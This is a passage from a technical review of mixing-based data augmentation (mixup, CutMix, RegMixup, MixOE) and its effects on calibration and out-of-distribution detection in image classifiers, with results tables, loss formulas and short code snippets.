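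Mixup can avoid the problem because an input in the overlap lies between examples of both classes. Mixtures there have labels from both, so the best prediction gives both a substantial probability. The proof covers a modified mixup that combines $d+1$ examples at a time, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, which would be 3,073 images per mixture for CIFAR. It also restricts which examples can be combined. Chidambaram and Ge conjecture that mixing two is enough for real neural networks.

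They tested this with two overlapping Gaussian clouds in 300 dimensions. The first column gives the distance between the centres in each coordinate, and the others give the ECE:

| Distance | Plain training with temperature scaling | Mixup, unscaled | Mixing five examples, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.041 | 0.116 | 0.198 |
| 0.05 | 0.405 | 0.148 | 0.055 |
| 0.01 | 0.469 | 0.195 | 0.102 |

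The temperatures in this experiment were probably far from the best ones. As the temperature rises, the probability of each class approaches 0.5 and the cross-entropy approaches 0.69, so a well-fitted temperature should give about 0.69 or less. Plain training with temperature scaling gave 3.73 and 4.30 in the two harder cases. The same problem appears on CIFAR-100 without any added label noise, where the scaled network had a cross-entropy of 5.50, compared with 4.61 for uniform guessing. The proof is therefore better evidence than these experiments.

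The proof is compatible with Wang and colleagues' findings because the two concern different data and measures. Wang and colleagues used benchmarks with mostly clear labels, and their main measure, ECE, covers only the confidence of the top class. In the tree example, a confidence of 0.5 in a class that is correct half the time is perfectly calibrated under ECE, even though the second tree's probability is about a hundred times too small. Mixup may help even after temperature scaling when experts disagree about many labels or when a system uses the probabilities of several classes. In those cases, cross-entropy is a better test than ECE alone.

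### Ensembles of mixup networks

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which usually makes it more accurate than any one of them. It is also less confident. If one network gives "dog" 0.8 and "cat" 0.2, and another gives the reverse, the average is 0.5 for each. The confidence of the averaged prediction can't exceed the average confidence of the members, and it is lower whenever they disagree about the top class.

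Averaging an ensemble's predictions helps when its members are overconfident, but it can worsen calibration when they are underconfident. Suppose each member has an accuracy of 0.80 and an average confidence of 0.76, and averaging raises the accuracy to 0.83 and lowers the confidence to 0.72. Each member is underconfident by 0.04, while the ensemble is underconfident by 0.11.

Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, found this effect on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three kinds of ensemble: four separately trained networks, four networks that share most of their weights (BatchEnsemble), and 20 predictions from a single network with random units switched off. Mixup at α = 1 improved the accuracy of all three but worsened their ECE. Strong label smoothing also harmed the calibration of ensembles, which again suggests that soft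 labels are the cause.

Their remedy, CAMixup, applies mixup only to classes on which the network is overconfident:

1. After each epoch, compute the accuracy and the average confidence for each class on a validation set.
2. If the confidence of a class is at least as high as its accuracy, use mixup on that class in the next epoch.
3. Otherwise, leave the images of that class unmixed.

On CIFAR-10, CAMixup used mixup on cats and dogs in more than 80% of epochs and on cars and ships in fewer than 10%. Wen and colleagues use λ = 0 to mean no mixing, but in their formula that value would replace the image with the one it is paired with. An implementation should set λ to 1 or skip the mixing step.

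With BatchEnsemble on CIFAR, CAMixup cut the ECE to less than a fifth of its value with mixup, and across all the ensembles it lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The effect was smaller on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 BatchEnsemble had an accuracy of 77.0% and an ECE of 2.0% without mixup, 77.5% and 2.1% with mixup, and 77.4% and 1.5% with CAMixup.

CAMixup also works together with AugMix, which blends several altered versions of one image and keeps its label. All the following results are for BatchEnsemble:

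| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 ECE (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 97.36 | 1.02 | 83.57 | 2.96 |
| AugMix and mixup | 97.52 | 1.71 | 83.77 | 4.19 |
| AugMix and CAMixup | 97.47 | 0.45 | 83.74 | 2.35 |

A simpler option is to fit a temperature to the ensemble. Rahaman and Thiery proposed this at about the same time, and Wen and colleagues found that adding temperature scaling to CAMixup can lower the test error further. The temperature should be fitted to the averaged predictions, because calibrating each member separately doesn't make the ensemble calibrated. An engineer can treat the logarithms of the averaged probabilities as logits and fit $T$ in the usual way.

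### CutMix and combined recipes

None of the comparisons above includes CutMix, and mixup's results may not apply to it. However, CutMix labels are about as soft as mixup labels, which suggests that CutMix also lowers confidence. At α = 1, the larger share of a CutMix label averages about 0.72, compared with 0.75 for mixup, because clipping shrinks the largest rectangles towards half the image.

Mixup fades both images, so a network can learn that a faint dog calls for a lower probability than a clear one. In a CutMix image, the visible part of the dog is as clear as in a photograph, but its area is smaller. The two methods may therefore lower a network's confidence on ordinary photographs by different amounts, especially when the animal is small or partly hidden. Measuring ECE separately for small and large objects would test this.

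The conventional ImageNet settings alternate mixup and CutMix and add label smoothing, so the largest entry in a training label averages about 0.67. A network trained this way may well be underconfident before correction, and a fitted temperature below 1 would confirm it. Finding out which of the three is responsible requires training with mixup alone, CutMix alone and label smoothing alone, then comparing the sign of the calibration error as well as the ECE before and after temperature scaling.

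## How ordinary mixing affects results on shifted and unfamiliar inputs

Ordinary mixing combines known examples only with each other, so the network never sees an outlier during training. Any improvement in OOD detection is a by-product. Mixup improved detection in one 2019 paper and made it much worse in another.

### Two tests with opposite results

Thulasidasan and colleagues trained VGG-16, a 16-layer network, on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They then showed it photographs from ImageNet classes that were absent from training, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the training images. The table gives the AUROC:

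| Method | Unseen ImageNet classes | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.806 | 0.733 |
| Plain training with temperature scaling | 0.562 | 0.542 |
| Dropout at test time, average of ten predictions | 0.789 | 0.706 |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 | 0.833 | 0.959 |

Mixup's gain is small on photographs and large on noise. With temperature scaling, AUROC falls almost to chance, which is surprising because other researchers have used temperature scaling to improve detectors. Thulasidasan and colleagues explain the fall by saying that scaling lowers confidence on known and unknown inputs alike, but lower scores do not reduce AUROC unless their order changes. With ten classes, temperature scaling can change the order somewhat, but such a large fall is a reason to treat the whole comparison with some caution.

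They also added increasingly strong random noise to the test images. The plain network's confidence fell at first and then rose again as the images moved far from the training data, so a detector with a fixed confidence threshold would have accepted images that were mostly noise. The mixup network's confidence fell gradually, along with its accuracy.

Yun and colleagues trained PyramidNet-200 on CIFAR-100 and used the maximum softmax probability to detect seven kinds of outlier. Five were sets of photographs: two versions of Tiny-ImageNet, two of the scene collection LSUN, and iSUN. The other two were uniform and Gaussian noise. They published the average over all seven and the result for each set, from which the averages for the photographs follow:

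| Training | TNR95, all seven (%) | TNR95, photographs (%) | AUROC, all seven | AUROC, photographs | AUROC, uniform noise | AUROC, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 26.3 | 34.7 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.892 | 0.907 |
| Mixup | 11.8 | 16.5 | 0.493 | 0.641 | 0.008 | 0.234 |
| Cutout | 18.8 | 26.3 | 0.687 | 0.842 | 0.356 | 0.243 |
| CutMix | 69.0 | 56.6 | 0.944 | 0.923 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

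An AUROC of 0.008 means that nearly every image of uniform noise got a higher confidence than nearly every real photograph. On the same noise, the plain network had an AUROC of 0.892 but a TNR95 of zero. This happens when all the noise images get almost the same confidence, below that of most known images but above that of the lowest 5%.

The network probably responds to all the noise images in nearly the same way. Testing on thousands of them is then little more informative than testing on one, and the result depends on how confident the network happens to be on that one image. This may be why mixup scored 0.959 on Gaussian noise in one paper and 0.234 in the other.

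### What could explain the conflict

The two noise sets explain only part of this result. Without them, CutMix's gain in TNR95 shrinks from 43 points to 22, but CutMix is still the best method and mixup the worst.

A later, larger comparison in *RegMixup* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2022) helps to test the other explanations. They trained a 28-layer wide ResNet and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, tested each network on three outlier sets, and averaged the results over five random seeds. Mixup had a lower AUROC than plain training in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The average drop was 0.033, much smaller than the 0.22 that Yun and colleagues found on photographs.

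Mixup can cause this harm without a large α. Pinto and colleagues chose an α of 0.3 based on validation accuracy, slightly below the 0.4 that had worked on STL-10. Yun and colleagues tried 0.5 and 1 for mixup but did not say which they used in the detection test, so a larger α may have made their result worse.

The choice of score doesn't explain the harm either. Pinto and colleagues scored most networks by a measure of uncertainty that falls as the sum of $e^{z_k}$ over all logits rises. This score damaged mixup's results, so they scored mixup by entropy instead:

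$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is high when the prediction spreads over many classes. Mixup did worse than plain training even with the score that worked better for it. Choosing scores by their detection results makes all the methods look slightly better than they are.

The remaining differences are the network and the data. Mixup harmed detection on three kinds of network and helped on VGG-16. STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images, a tenth as many as CIFAR, so plain training may have overfitted more, leaving more for mixup to correct. None of the three papers tested detection with VGG-16 on CIFAR, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

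Experiments by Pinto and colleagues did not consistently support CutMix's large gain. Its AUROC was higher than that of plain training in six of the 12 comparisons and lower in the other six. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as outliers, AUROC was 0.932 with plain training and 0.830 with CutMix.

### Why low confidence is not enough

Mixup can lower a network's confidence on outliers and still make them harder to tell apart from known images, so outlier confidence alone can be misleading. Suppose a plain network gives three known images confidences of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90, and three outliers 0.93, 0.80 and 0.70. The known image has the higher confidence in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. A mixup network gives the known images 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70, and the outliers 0.79, 0.72 and 0.60. Its average confidence on the outliers is 0.70 instead of 0.81,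 but the known image has the higher confidence in only six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

Yun and colleagues read their results as a sign that mixup makes a network more overconfident on OOD inputs. A low AUROC doesn't establish that, because it can also result from low confidence on known images. Pinto and colleagues found evidence that mixup lowers confidence in this way. They took 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes, blended each pair at 20 evenly spaced ratios, and measured the entropy of the predictions. Entropy was low at every ratio with plain training, but mixup raised it at almost every ratio, including those where the image was nearly unmixed.

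Their explanation is that a mixup network rarely trains on a clean image and so learns to predict a softened label for everything. This is somewhat overstated for small α. At α = 0.3, about 28% of mixtures contain at least 99% of one image, so their labels are almost one-class.

The temperatures that Pinto and colleagues fitted also only partly support the explanation. For the mixup networks they were 0.73 and 0.82 on CIFAR-10, which indicates underconfidence, and 1.09 and 1.21 on CIFAR-100, which indicates mild overconfidence. The average drop in AUROC was larger on CIFAR-10 (0.046) than on CIFAR-100 (0.020), as one would expect. But AUROC still fell on CIFAR-100, so low confidence on known images can't be the whole cause.

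### How soft labels can disturb the order of predictions

Soft labels may also change which inputs get the higher scores. The best evidence comes from label smoothing. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) studied selective classification, in which a system rejects its least confident predictions to make fewer mistakes on the rest. Like OOD detection, it depends only on the order of the scores, but its purpose is to catch wrong answers on known classes.

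They trained networks on ImageNet and on street scenes, and varied only the strength of the smoothing. Smoothing often lowered the error slightly when the system accepted every prediction, but it made rejection worse, and stronger smoothing made it worse still. When they required an error of at most 1% on accepted ImageNet images, the smoothed networks could accept almost none.

Their explanation starts from the gradient of the loss. Let $q_k$ be the true probability of class $k$ for an input, $p_k$ the predicted probability, $z_k$ the logit and $K$ the number of classes. For cross-entropy without smoothing,

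$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k.$$

Smoothing of strength $a$ replaces $q_k$ with $(1-a)\,q_k + a/K$, which adds

$$a\left(q_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

to the gradient. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so this term pushes the predicted class's logit down, and it pushes harder the more likely the prediction is to be right. Take two predictions with the same confidence, one of which is right with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.50. With $a = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the extra push is 0.095 on the better prediction and 0.050 on the worse one. The better prediction therefore loses more confidence.

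Smoothing would preserve the order if the network fitted the true probabilities perfectly, because it shrinks all of them in the same way. The damage comes from inputs that the network fits poorly, and shifted images are a likely source of these. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and accepted the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence:

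| Smoothing | Photographs accepted | Error on them (%) | Sketches accepted | Error on them (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,940 | 1.2 | 1,148 | 6.4 |
| 0.1 | 7,422 | 2.3 | 1,666 | 17.8 |
| 0.2 | 6,808 | 3.3 | 2,280 | 24.1 |
| 0.3 | 6,726 | 3.8 | 2,362 | 27.4 |

Smoothing of 0.1, the usual strength in ImageNet recipes, raised the number of accepted errors from 168 to 470.

A correction after training recovered most of the loss. Logit normalisation subtracts the mean logit $\bar z$, divides by the overall size of the logits, and uses the largest result as the score:

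$$s(x) = \max_k \frac{z_k - \bar z}{\left(\sum_j |z_j - \bar z|^r\right)^{1/r}}$$

The power $r$ is chosen using validation images. In the smoothed networks, wrong predictions tended to have a larger top logit than right ones with the same softmax confidence, and the division penalises large logits. The division made little difference to networks trained without smoothing.

These results are only suggestive for mixup. Xia and colleagues deliberately left mixup and CutMix out of their experiments and did not test detection of new classes, but they cite an earlier study in which mixup made it harder to reject wrong predictions. Their derivation doesn't carry over directly, because it assumes that the image stays the same while its label becomes softer. In mixup, a label of 0.8 dog comes with an image that is 80% dog, so a network can learn to give soft predictions only for blends. Whether logit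 normalisation helps a mixup network is still unknown, but testing it on saved logits takes a few minutes.

### RegMixup: adding back the clean images

Pinto and colleagues proposed a simple remedy. Their method, RegMixup, trains on each clean image as well as on a mixture:

$$L = \ell\big(p(x_a),\, y_a\big) + \eta\,\ell\big(p(\tilde x),\, \tilde y\big)$$

Here $\tilde x$ and $\tilde y$ are an ordinary mixup image and its label, and $\eta$ sets the weight of the mixed part. A value of 1 worked well, and the results did not depend much on it. In the notation of the earlier code:

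```
loss = cross_entropy(net(x), y) + eta * cross_entropy(net(x_mix), y_mix)
```

Each step processes twice as many images, and Pinto and colleagues report that training takes about 1.5 times as long as plain training. Prediction takes the same compute as before.

The clean term changes which α works best. Ordinary mixup trains the network almost entirely on mixtures, so they have to resemble real images, which favours a small α. In RegMixup the network learns what real images look like from the clean images, so the mixtures can be much stronger. On CIFAR-100 with the wide ResNet, raising α from 0.3 to 10 lowered validation accuracy from 81.1% to 79.2% with ordinary mixup but raised it from 81.8% to 82.5% with RegMixup.

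Pinto and colleagues chose α = 20 for CIFAR-10 and α = 10 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. At α = 20, about 95% of mixing ratios lie between 0.35 and 0.65. The network therefore trains on clean images with one-class labels and on heavy blends, which look like nothing in the dataset and have labels split almost evenly between two classes. In the blending test described above, RegMixup's entropy was low at both ends and high in between. The blends act as a rough substitute for outliers, although their labels divide the probability between two classes instead of spreading it over all of them.

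The next table shows the AUROC for the wide ResNet. The alternating recipe, which picks mixup or CutMix at random for each batch, comes from recent methods for training vision transformers. The ensemble consists of five separately trained networks.

| Training | CIFAR-10 known: CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 known: SVHN | CIFAR-10 known: Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100 known: CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 known: SVHN | CIFAR-100 known: Tiny-ImageNet |
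|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.886 | 0.960 | 0.864 | 0.811 | 0.797 | 0.810 |
| Mixup | 0.832 | 0.875 | 0.840 | 0.784 | 0.787 | 0.806 |
| CutMix | 0.887 | 0.923 | 0.917 | 0.791 | 0.852 | 0.811 |
| Alternating mixup and CutMix | 0.892 | 0.835 | 0.909 | 0.808 | 0.854 | 0.813 |
| RegMixup | 0.896 | 0.967 | 0.902 | 0.813 | 0.893 | 0.831 |
| Ensemble of five, plain | 0.913 | 0.975 | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.851 | 0.834 |

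Counting ResNet-50, RegMixup beat plain training in all 12 comparisons and CutMix in 11. But RegMixup's gain over plain training was small for near OOD data, between 0.001 and 0.010 when one CIFAR dataset was known and the other supplied the outliers. With ImageNet as the known data and ImageNet-O, a difficult set, as the outliers, the AUROC was 0.560 for plain training, 0.555 for mixup and 0.571 for RegMixup, so none of the three was much better than guessing.

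Adding clean images helped mixup but lowered CutMix's AUROC in eight of the 12 comparisons. The lack of clean images is therefore a plausible cause of mixup's poor detection results, but adding them does not always improve detection.

### Accuracy under shift

Mixup often does better when the classes stay the same and only the images change. Pinto and colleagues tested the same networks on corrupted versions of the CIFAR test images, with 15 kinds of damage at five strengths, and on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set for the CIFAR-10 classes. The figures are accuracies in per cent for the wide ResNet:

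| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-10.2 | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.1 | 76.6 | 84.8 | 52.5 |
| Mixup | 97.0 | 81.7 | 86.6 | 57.0 |
| CutMix | 96.7 | 71.4 | 87.1 | 46.6 |
| Alternating mixup and CutMix | 97.2 | 77.6 | 87.9 | 54.9 |
| RegMixup | 97.5 | 83.1 | 88.1 | 59.4 |
| AugMix | 96.4 | 90.0 | 85.9 | 68.2 |

Mixup raised accuracy on corrupted images by about five points in the same experiments where it made detection worse. CutMix lowered that accuracy by five to six points but helped on the new photographs. ResNet-50 showed the same pattern on corrupted images. One possible reason is that noise and blur alter the whole image, while CutMix leaves fine texture intact and so doesn't discourage a network from relying on it.

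CutMix does help when part of an image is hidden. When Yun and colleagues blacked out the centre or the border of ImageNet images, networks trained with CutMix or Cutout made far fewer errors than the plain network, while mixup helped only slightly. Pinto and colleagues suspect that AugMix leads on corrupted images partly because its alterations are similar to the test corruptions, though not the same, since it does worse than RegMixup on new photographs.

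Mixup's gains on ImageNet were uneven. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 36.4% to 39.1% on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions, and from 24.7% to 26.3% on sketches. Accuracy changed by only 0.05 points on a newly collected set of ordinary photographs.

Some methods address distribution shift by choosing which examples to mix, such as only pairs from different classes or different hospitals. This selective mixup changes the balance of the training data as well as the images. Suppose 90% of the training images show cats and 10% show dogs. If every mixture combines a cat with a dog, the average label is half cat and half dog, so the network trains on balanced classes. This rebalancing alone helps if dogs are more common in the test data than in the original training data.

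*Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad, 2023) found that this hidden resampling accounts for much of the improvement that earlier papers had credited to mixing. A fair test of selective mixup therefore compares it with a network trained on the same selection of examples without blending them.

### CutMix in semantic segmentation

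The most recent evidence concerns semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. In *The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf and Ulrich (2026) trained three versions of DeepLabV3+, a convolutional network, and three of SegFormer, a transformer, each with and without CutMix. They trained them on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes.

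They marked the half of each image's pixels with the highest entropy as uncertain and measured how many of the wrong pixels fell into that half. Random marking would catch 50%. They measured segmentation quality by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. Each cell gives the result without CutMix and then with it:

| Network | mIoU | ECE | Wrong pixels marked uncertain (%) |
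|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, ResNet-34 | 0.743 / 0.743 | 0.033 / 0.027 | 73.1 / 83.8 |
| DeepLabV3+, ResNet-101 | 0.774 / 0.754 | 0.034 / 0.033 | 79.7 / 84.8 |
| DeepLabV3+, ResNet-152 | 0.762 / 0.774 | 0.034 / 0.034 | 77.7 / 81.7 |
| SegFormer B0 | 0.658 / 0.688 | 0.034 / 0.034 | 71.3 / 80.7 |
| SegFormer B3 | 0.759 / 0.771 | 0.032 / 0.034 | 70.7 / 75.8 |
| SegFormer B5 | 0.788 / 0.773 | 0.027 / 0.033 | 76.6 / 72.1 |

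CutMix improved five of the six networks' detection of their own errors by 4 to 11 percentage points and had little effect on the segmentation itself. Landgraf and Ulrich attribute the exception, SegFormer B5, to an unlucky choice of checkpoint. That may be right, but the other networks' results also come from one checkpoint each, so luck could have inflated some of the gains too.

The researchers then added artificial fog to the test images. In the densest fog, CutMix changed the mIoU by between −0.020 and +0.032, and it improved calibration and error detection for most networks. Fog is a covariate shift, so these results are evidence that CutMix can help a system notice its mistakes in bad weather. The study included no objects from new classes, so it didn't test whether the system would notice an unknown object on the road.

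In segmentation, unlike in classification, CutMix can move each pixel's label with the pixel, so that no label becomes soft. Landgraf and Ulrich give the formula for classification, which averages the labels, and do not discuss this difference. If they moved the labels with the pixels, their results would fit the view that soft labels cause much of the trouble in classification.

### Deciding whether to use ordinary mixing

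If a system will reject unfamiliar inputs by their softmax confidence, plain training is a safer starting point than mixup alone. The effects of CutMix and the alternating recipe are harder to predict. The alternating recipe beat plain training in nine of the 12 comparisons by Pinto and colleagues, but its AUROC fell by 0.125 in one comparison with images of house numbers. RegMixup is the best candidate when the project also needs the accuracy that mixing brings.

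To decide whether to use mixing, an engineer should train the intended network with and without it, using several seeds for each, and compare AUROC and TNR95 on outliers like those expected in use. Results on noise images should be reported separately and left out of the average. The score, such as maximum softmax probability, entropy or normalised logits, should be chosen separately for each network, using different outliers from those in the final comparison.

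Mixing sometimes improves accuracy but makes the model worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. A project that can run a second network can classify with the mixed one and use one trained without mixing to decide which inputs to reject, which takes about twice the computation per input. A project that must use a published checkpoint should look up its training recipe first, because a model trained with mixup, CutMix and label smoothing may be poor at telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones despite its high accuracy. In that case, the easiest thing to try is a different detection score. If real outliers are available, the model can also be trained further on them.

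## Making synthetic outliers from known data and an outlier set

An auxiliary outlier set contains real images from outside the known classes, which researchers can gather from the web without labelling them. A classifier can train on these images directly and learn to give them low confidence. It can also train on mixtures of outliers and known images. The mixtures lie closer to the known classes, where detectors make most of their mistakes.

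### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed outlier exposure in 2018. It adds one term to the ordinary loss. Let $x$ be a known image with label $y$, $x_{\text{out}}$ an outlier, and $U$ the uniform label, which gives each of the $K$ known classes a probability of $1/K$. The loss is

$$L = \ell\big(p(x),\, y\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(p(x_{\text{out}}),\, U\big),$$

where β sets the weight of the outliers. The gradient of the added cross-entropy with respect to logit $z_k$ is

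$$p_k - \frac{1}{K},$$

so training lowers the logit of any class that has more than an equal share of the probability and raises the others. The term is smallest, at $\ln K$, when all classes have the same probability. After training, the detector uses the maximum softmax probability as before.

Outlier exposure works very well on images that clearly differ from the known classes. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested it in *OpenMix* on a 110-layer ResNet, with CIFAR-10 as the known data and six sets of house numbers, textures and scenes as outliers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, the network accepted 51.7% of the outliers without outlier exposure and 5.3% with it.

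The added term doesn't control predictions between the known images and the outliers. Suppose each input is a single number, with a known class at 0 and the training outliers at 10. The loss is low for any network whose confidence is high at 0 and $1/K$ at 10, whether the confidence drops at 1 or at 9. If a new class lies at 2, only the network whose confidence drops at 1 will reject it.

In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap with real images. They trained classifiers on fine-grained datasets, whose classes closely resemble one another, such as bird species. They plotted the network's 2,048 features in two dimensions, using a projection fitted only to known data. The far OOD images lay in a compact region surrounded by training outliers. Images of new species were much more spread out, and many lay near or among the known classes, where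 there were few training outliers. A two-dimensional plot leaves out most of what the features contain, but the detection results below agree with it.

### Mixture Outlier Exposure

Zhang and colleagues fill the gap with mixtures of known images and outliers. Their method, Mixture Outlier Exposure (MixOE), works as follows:

1. Collect an outlier set and remove images related to the known classes.
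2. Train the classifier on the known data in the ordinary way.
3. For each batch of known images, load an equal number of outliers and draw λ from Beta(α, α).
4. Mix each known image with an outlier, either by blending, as in mixup, or by pasting, as in CutMix. The share of the known image is λ.
5. Give the mixture the label $\tilde y = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)\,U$.
6. Fine-tune the classifier for a few epochs on the clean images and the mixtures, with the loss

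$$L = \ell\big(p(x),\, y\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(p(\tilde x),\, \tilde y\big).$$

In the notation of the earlier code, the blending version is:

```
lam   = beta_draw(alpha, alpha)
x_mix = lam * x + (1 - lam) * x_out
y_mix = lam * y + (1 - lam) / K
loss  = cross_entropy(net(x), y) + beta * cross_entropy(net(x_mix), y_mix)
```

The pasting version can use the CutMix code with `x_out` as the source of the patch. The code should correct λ for clipping before computing the label.

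With 200 known classes and λ = 0.5, the label gives the true class

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times \frac{1}{200} = 0.5025$$

and each of the other 199 classes 0.0025. At λ = 1 the label is the ordinary one-class label, and at λ = 0 it is uniform, which makes outlier exposure a special case of MixOE. In the one-dimensional example, a mixture at 2 contains 80% of the known image, so its target confidence is 0.801. A network that fits this target gives the new class at 2 a lower confidence than the known class, and a threshold between the two values will separate them.

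As with ordinary mixup, soft labels keep the loss on mixtures high. With the label above, the loss cannot fall below 3.33, so an engineer should plot the clean and mixed losses separately.

### Filtering the outlier set

Zhang and colleagues took their outliers from WebVision, a collection of images found by searching Google and Flickr for the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They removed 491,000 images from categories related to aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds, which left 1.95 million. Ten epochs of fine-tuning used at most 70,000 of these, so a much smaller set would have been enough.

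The filter removes images of known classes, which would teach the network to be uncertain about classes it has to recognize, and images of the test outliers, which would make the results look better than they would be on unfamiliar inputs. Only the first concern applies to a deployed system. If a team has pictures of the new bird species it expects to encounter, it should train on them and test on other species.

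Removing categories doesn't guarantee that the images are clean, since a photograph found by searching for "lakeside" may still show a duck. A simple extra check is to run the trained classifier on the outlier set and look through the images it classifies most confidently.

All of the networks also started from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains birds, butterflies, cars and aircraft. The filter did not affect this earlier training. The comparison is fair because every method had the same starting point, but detection might be harder for a network that had never seen such images.

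### What MixOE achieved

Zhang and colleagues built four tests from datasets of aircraft models, car models, butterfly species and North American bird species. In each dataset, they held out some classes as near OOD data and trained on the remaining classes, which numbered between 90 and 200. They used images from the other three datasets as far OOD data. They repeated this with three random choices of held-out classes.

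They trained a ResNet-50 for 90 epochs and then fine-tuned it for 10 more with each method that uses outliers. MixOE used one outlier per known image, while outlier exposure used two. They chose α and β on held-out known images and WebVision images, without using the test outliers.

The first table shows TNR95 for near OOD data, averaged over the three splits. The baseline is the maximum softmax probability of the network without fine-tuning, and the other columns show the change from the baseline in percentage points. "CutMix alone" means fine-tuning on clean images and on mixtures of known images, without outliers.

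| Known data | Baseline (%) | Outlier exposure | CutMix alone | MixOE, blending | MixOE, pasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 21.4 | −1.3 | +3.5 | +6.1 | +8.0 |
| Cars | 56.1 | −3.6 | +9.1 | +6.9 | +12.8 |
| Butterflies | 32.8 | −1.8 | +2.4 | +5.7 | +7.4 |
| Birds | 22.4 | −1.0 | +2.3 | +4.3 | +4.3 |

The second table gives the same figures for far OOD data:

| Known data | Baseline (%) | Outlier exposure | CutMix alone | MixOE, blending | MixOE, pasting |
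|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 71.2 | +27.6 | −4.1 | +20.0 | +28.0 |
| Cars | 87.4 | +12.5 | −12.2 | +12.2 | +12.5 |
| Butterflies | 88.5 | +4.9 | −2.9 | +6.4 | +5.4 |
| Birds | 68.7 | +29.3 | −4.4 | +17.6 | +23.2 |

Outlier exposure greatly improved far OOD detection but slightly reduced near OOD detection on all four datasets. MixOE improved both, but its near OOD gains were modest in absolute terms. On birds, TNR95 rose from 22.4% to 26.7%, so the detector still accepted almost three quarters of the images of new species.

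The results also varied between splits. With blending, near OOD detection fell from 18.5% to 16.5% on one of the three aircraft splits. This drop could be chance, because each aircraft split has only about 330 held-out images, which gives a single rate a standard error of more than two points. Pasting improved near OOD detection on all 12 splits, which is stronger evidence than any single gain. Pasting also raised the average near AUROC by 0.020 to 0.026 on every dataset.

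Averaged over the four datasets, CutMix alone raised near TNR95 by 4.3 points and MixOE with pasting raised it by 8.1, so about half of the near gain came without any outliers. A project without an outlier set can therefore get part of the benefit. This agrees with the results of RegMixup, which also trains on clean images alongside mixtures. But CutMix alone made far OOD detection worse on every dataset. A label that mixes two known classes always has a top probability of at least one half, so the network does not learn to give any input very low confidence.

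On birds, outlier exposure beat both versions of MixOE at detecting far OOD images. One likely reason is that MixOE rarely trains on anything close to a pure outlier. At α = 1, only 5% of blends contain at least 95% of the outlier.

MixOE also raised average classification accuracy over the four datasets, by 0.9 points with blending and 1.1 with pasting, while outlier exposure lowered it by 0.3. Both methods used the ten extra epochs of training, so those can't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the mixtures closest to known images act as ordinary augmentation, which helps because the datasets have only tens of images per class.

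Other projects can start from the chosen settings. For blending, α = 1 was best on all four datasets. For pasting, the best α was 2 on aircraft and cars and 1 on butterflies and birds. The best weight β was always 5, the largest value tried, so a larger weight might work better.

### Why mixup plus outlier exposure failed

When Zhang and colleagues added ordinary mixup between known images to outlier exposure, accuracy fell by as much as 10%. TNR95 was as much as 10% below the baseline for far OOD data and as much as 20% below it for near OOD data.

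They attribute this to conflicting labels, a form of manifold intrusion. In their plots, mixtures of two known images often landed in the same region as the outliers. Suppose a half-and-half blend of a robin and a wren has the same features as an outlier. The blend's label is 0.5 robin and 0.5 wren, while the outlier's label is 0.005 for each of 200 species. If the two occur equally often, the best prediction for those features is the average of the labels, which is about 0.25 for each of the two birds and 0.0025 for every other species. This is far from both labels, and the network can't fit either one.

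MixOE blends known images with outliers, never with images from other known classes. Labels move toward uniform as the mixtures get closer to an outlier, so images in the same region tend to have similar labels. Some conflicts remain, as when an outlier patch pasted into a bird photo covers only sky, which lowers the bird's label below 1 even though the bird is still fully visible. The correct class still has the highest label value in these cases, which may be why they do less harm.

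### Widening the outlier set itself

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* that detectors trained on outliers fail mainly because the outliers are not varied enough. Their method, diverseMix, creates new outliers by blending pairs of existing ones.

Their theory considers all detectors that make no mistakes on the known data and the training outliers. These detectors can still disagree about other images, and the bound on the test error includes the worst case among them. Adding new kinds of outlier rules some of these detectors out. If $H_{\text{wide}}$ is the set that remains and $H$ the original set, then

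$$H_{\text{wide}} \subset H \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \max_{h \in H_{\text{wide}}} \text{error}(h) \;\le\; \max_{h \in H} \text{error}(h).$$

The set of all blends of two outliers contains the original outliers (at λ = 1) and new images, so the same argument applies to mixing.

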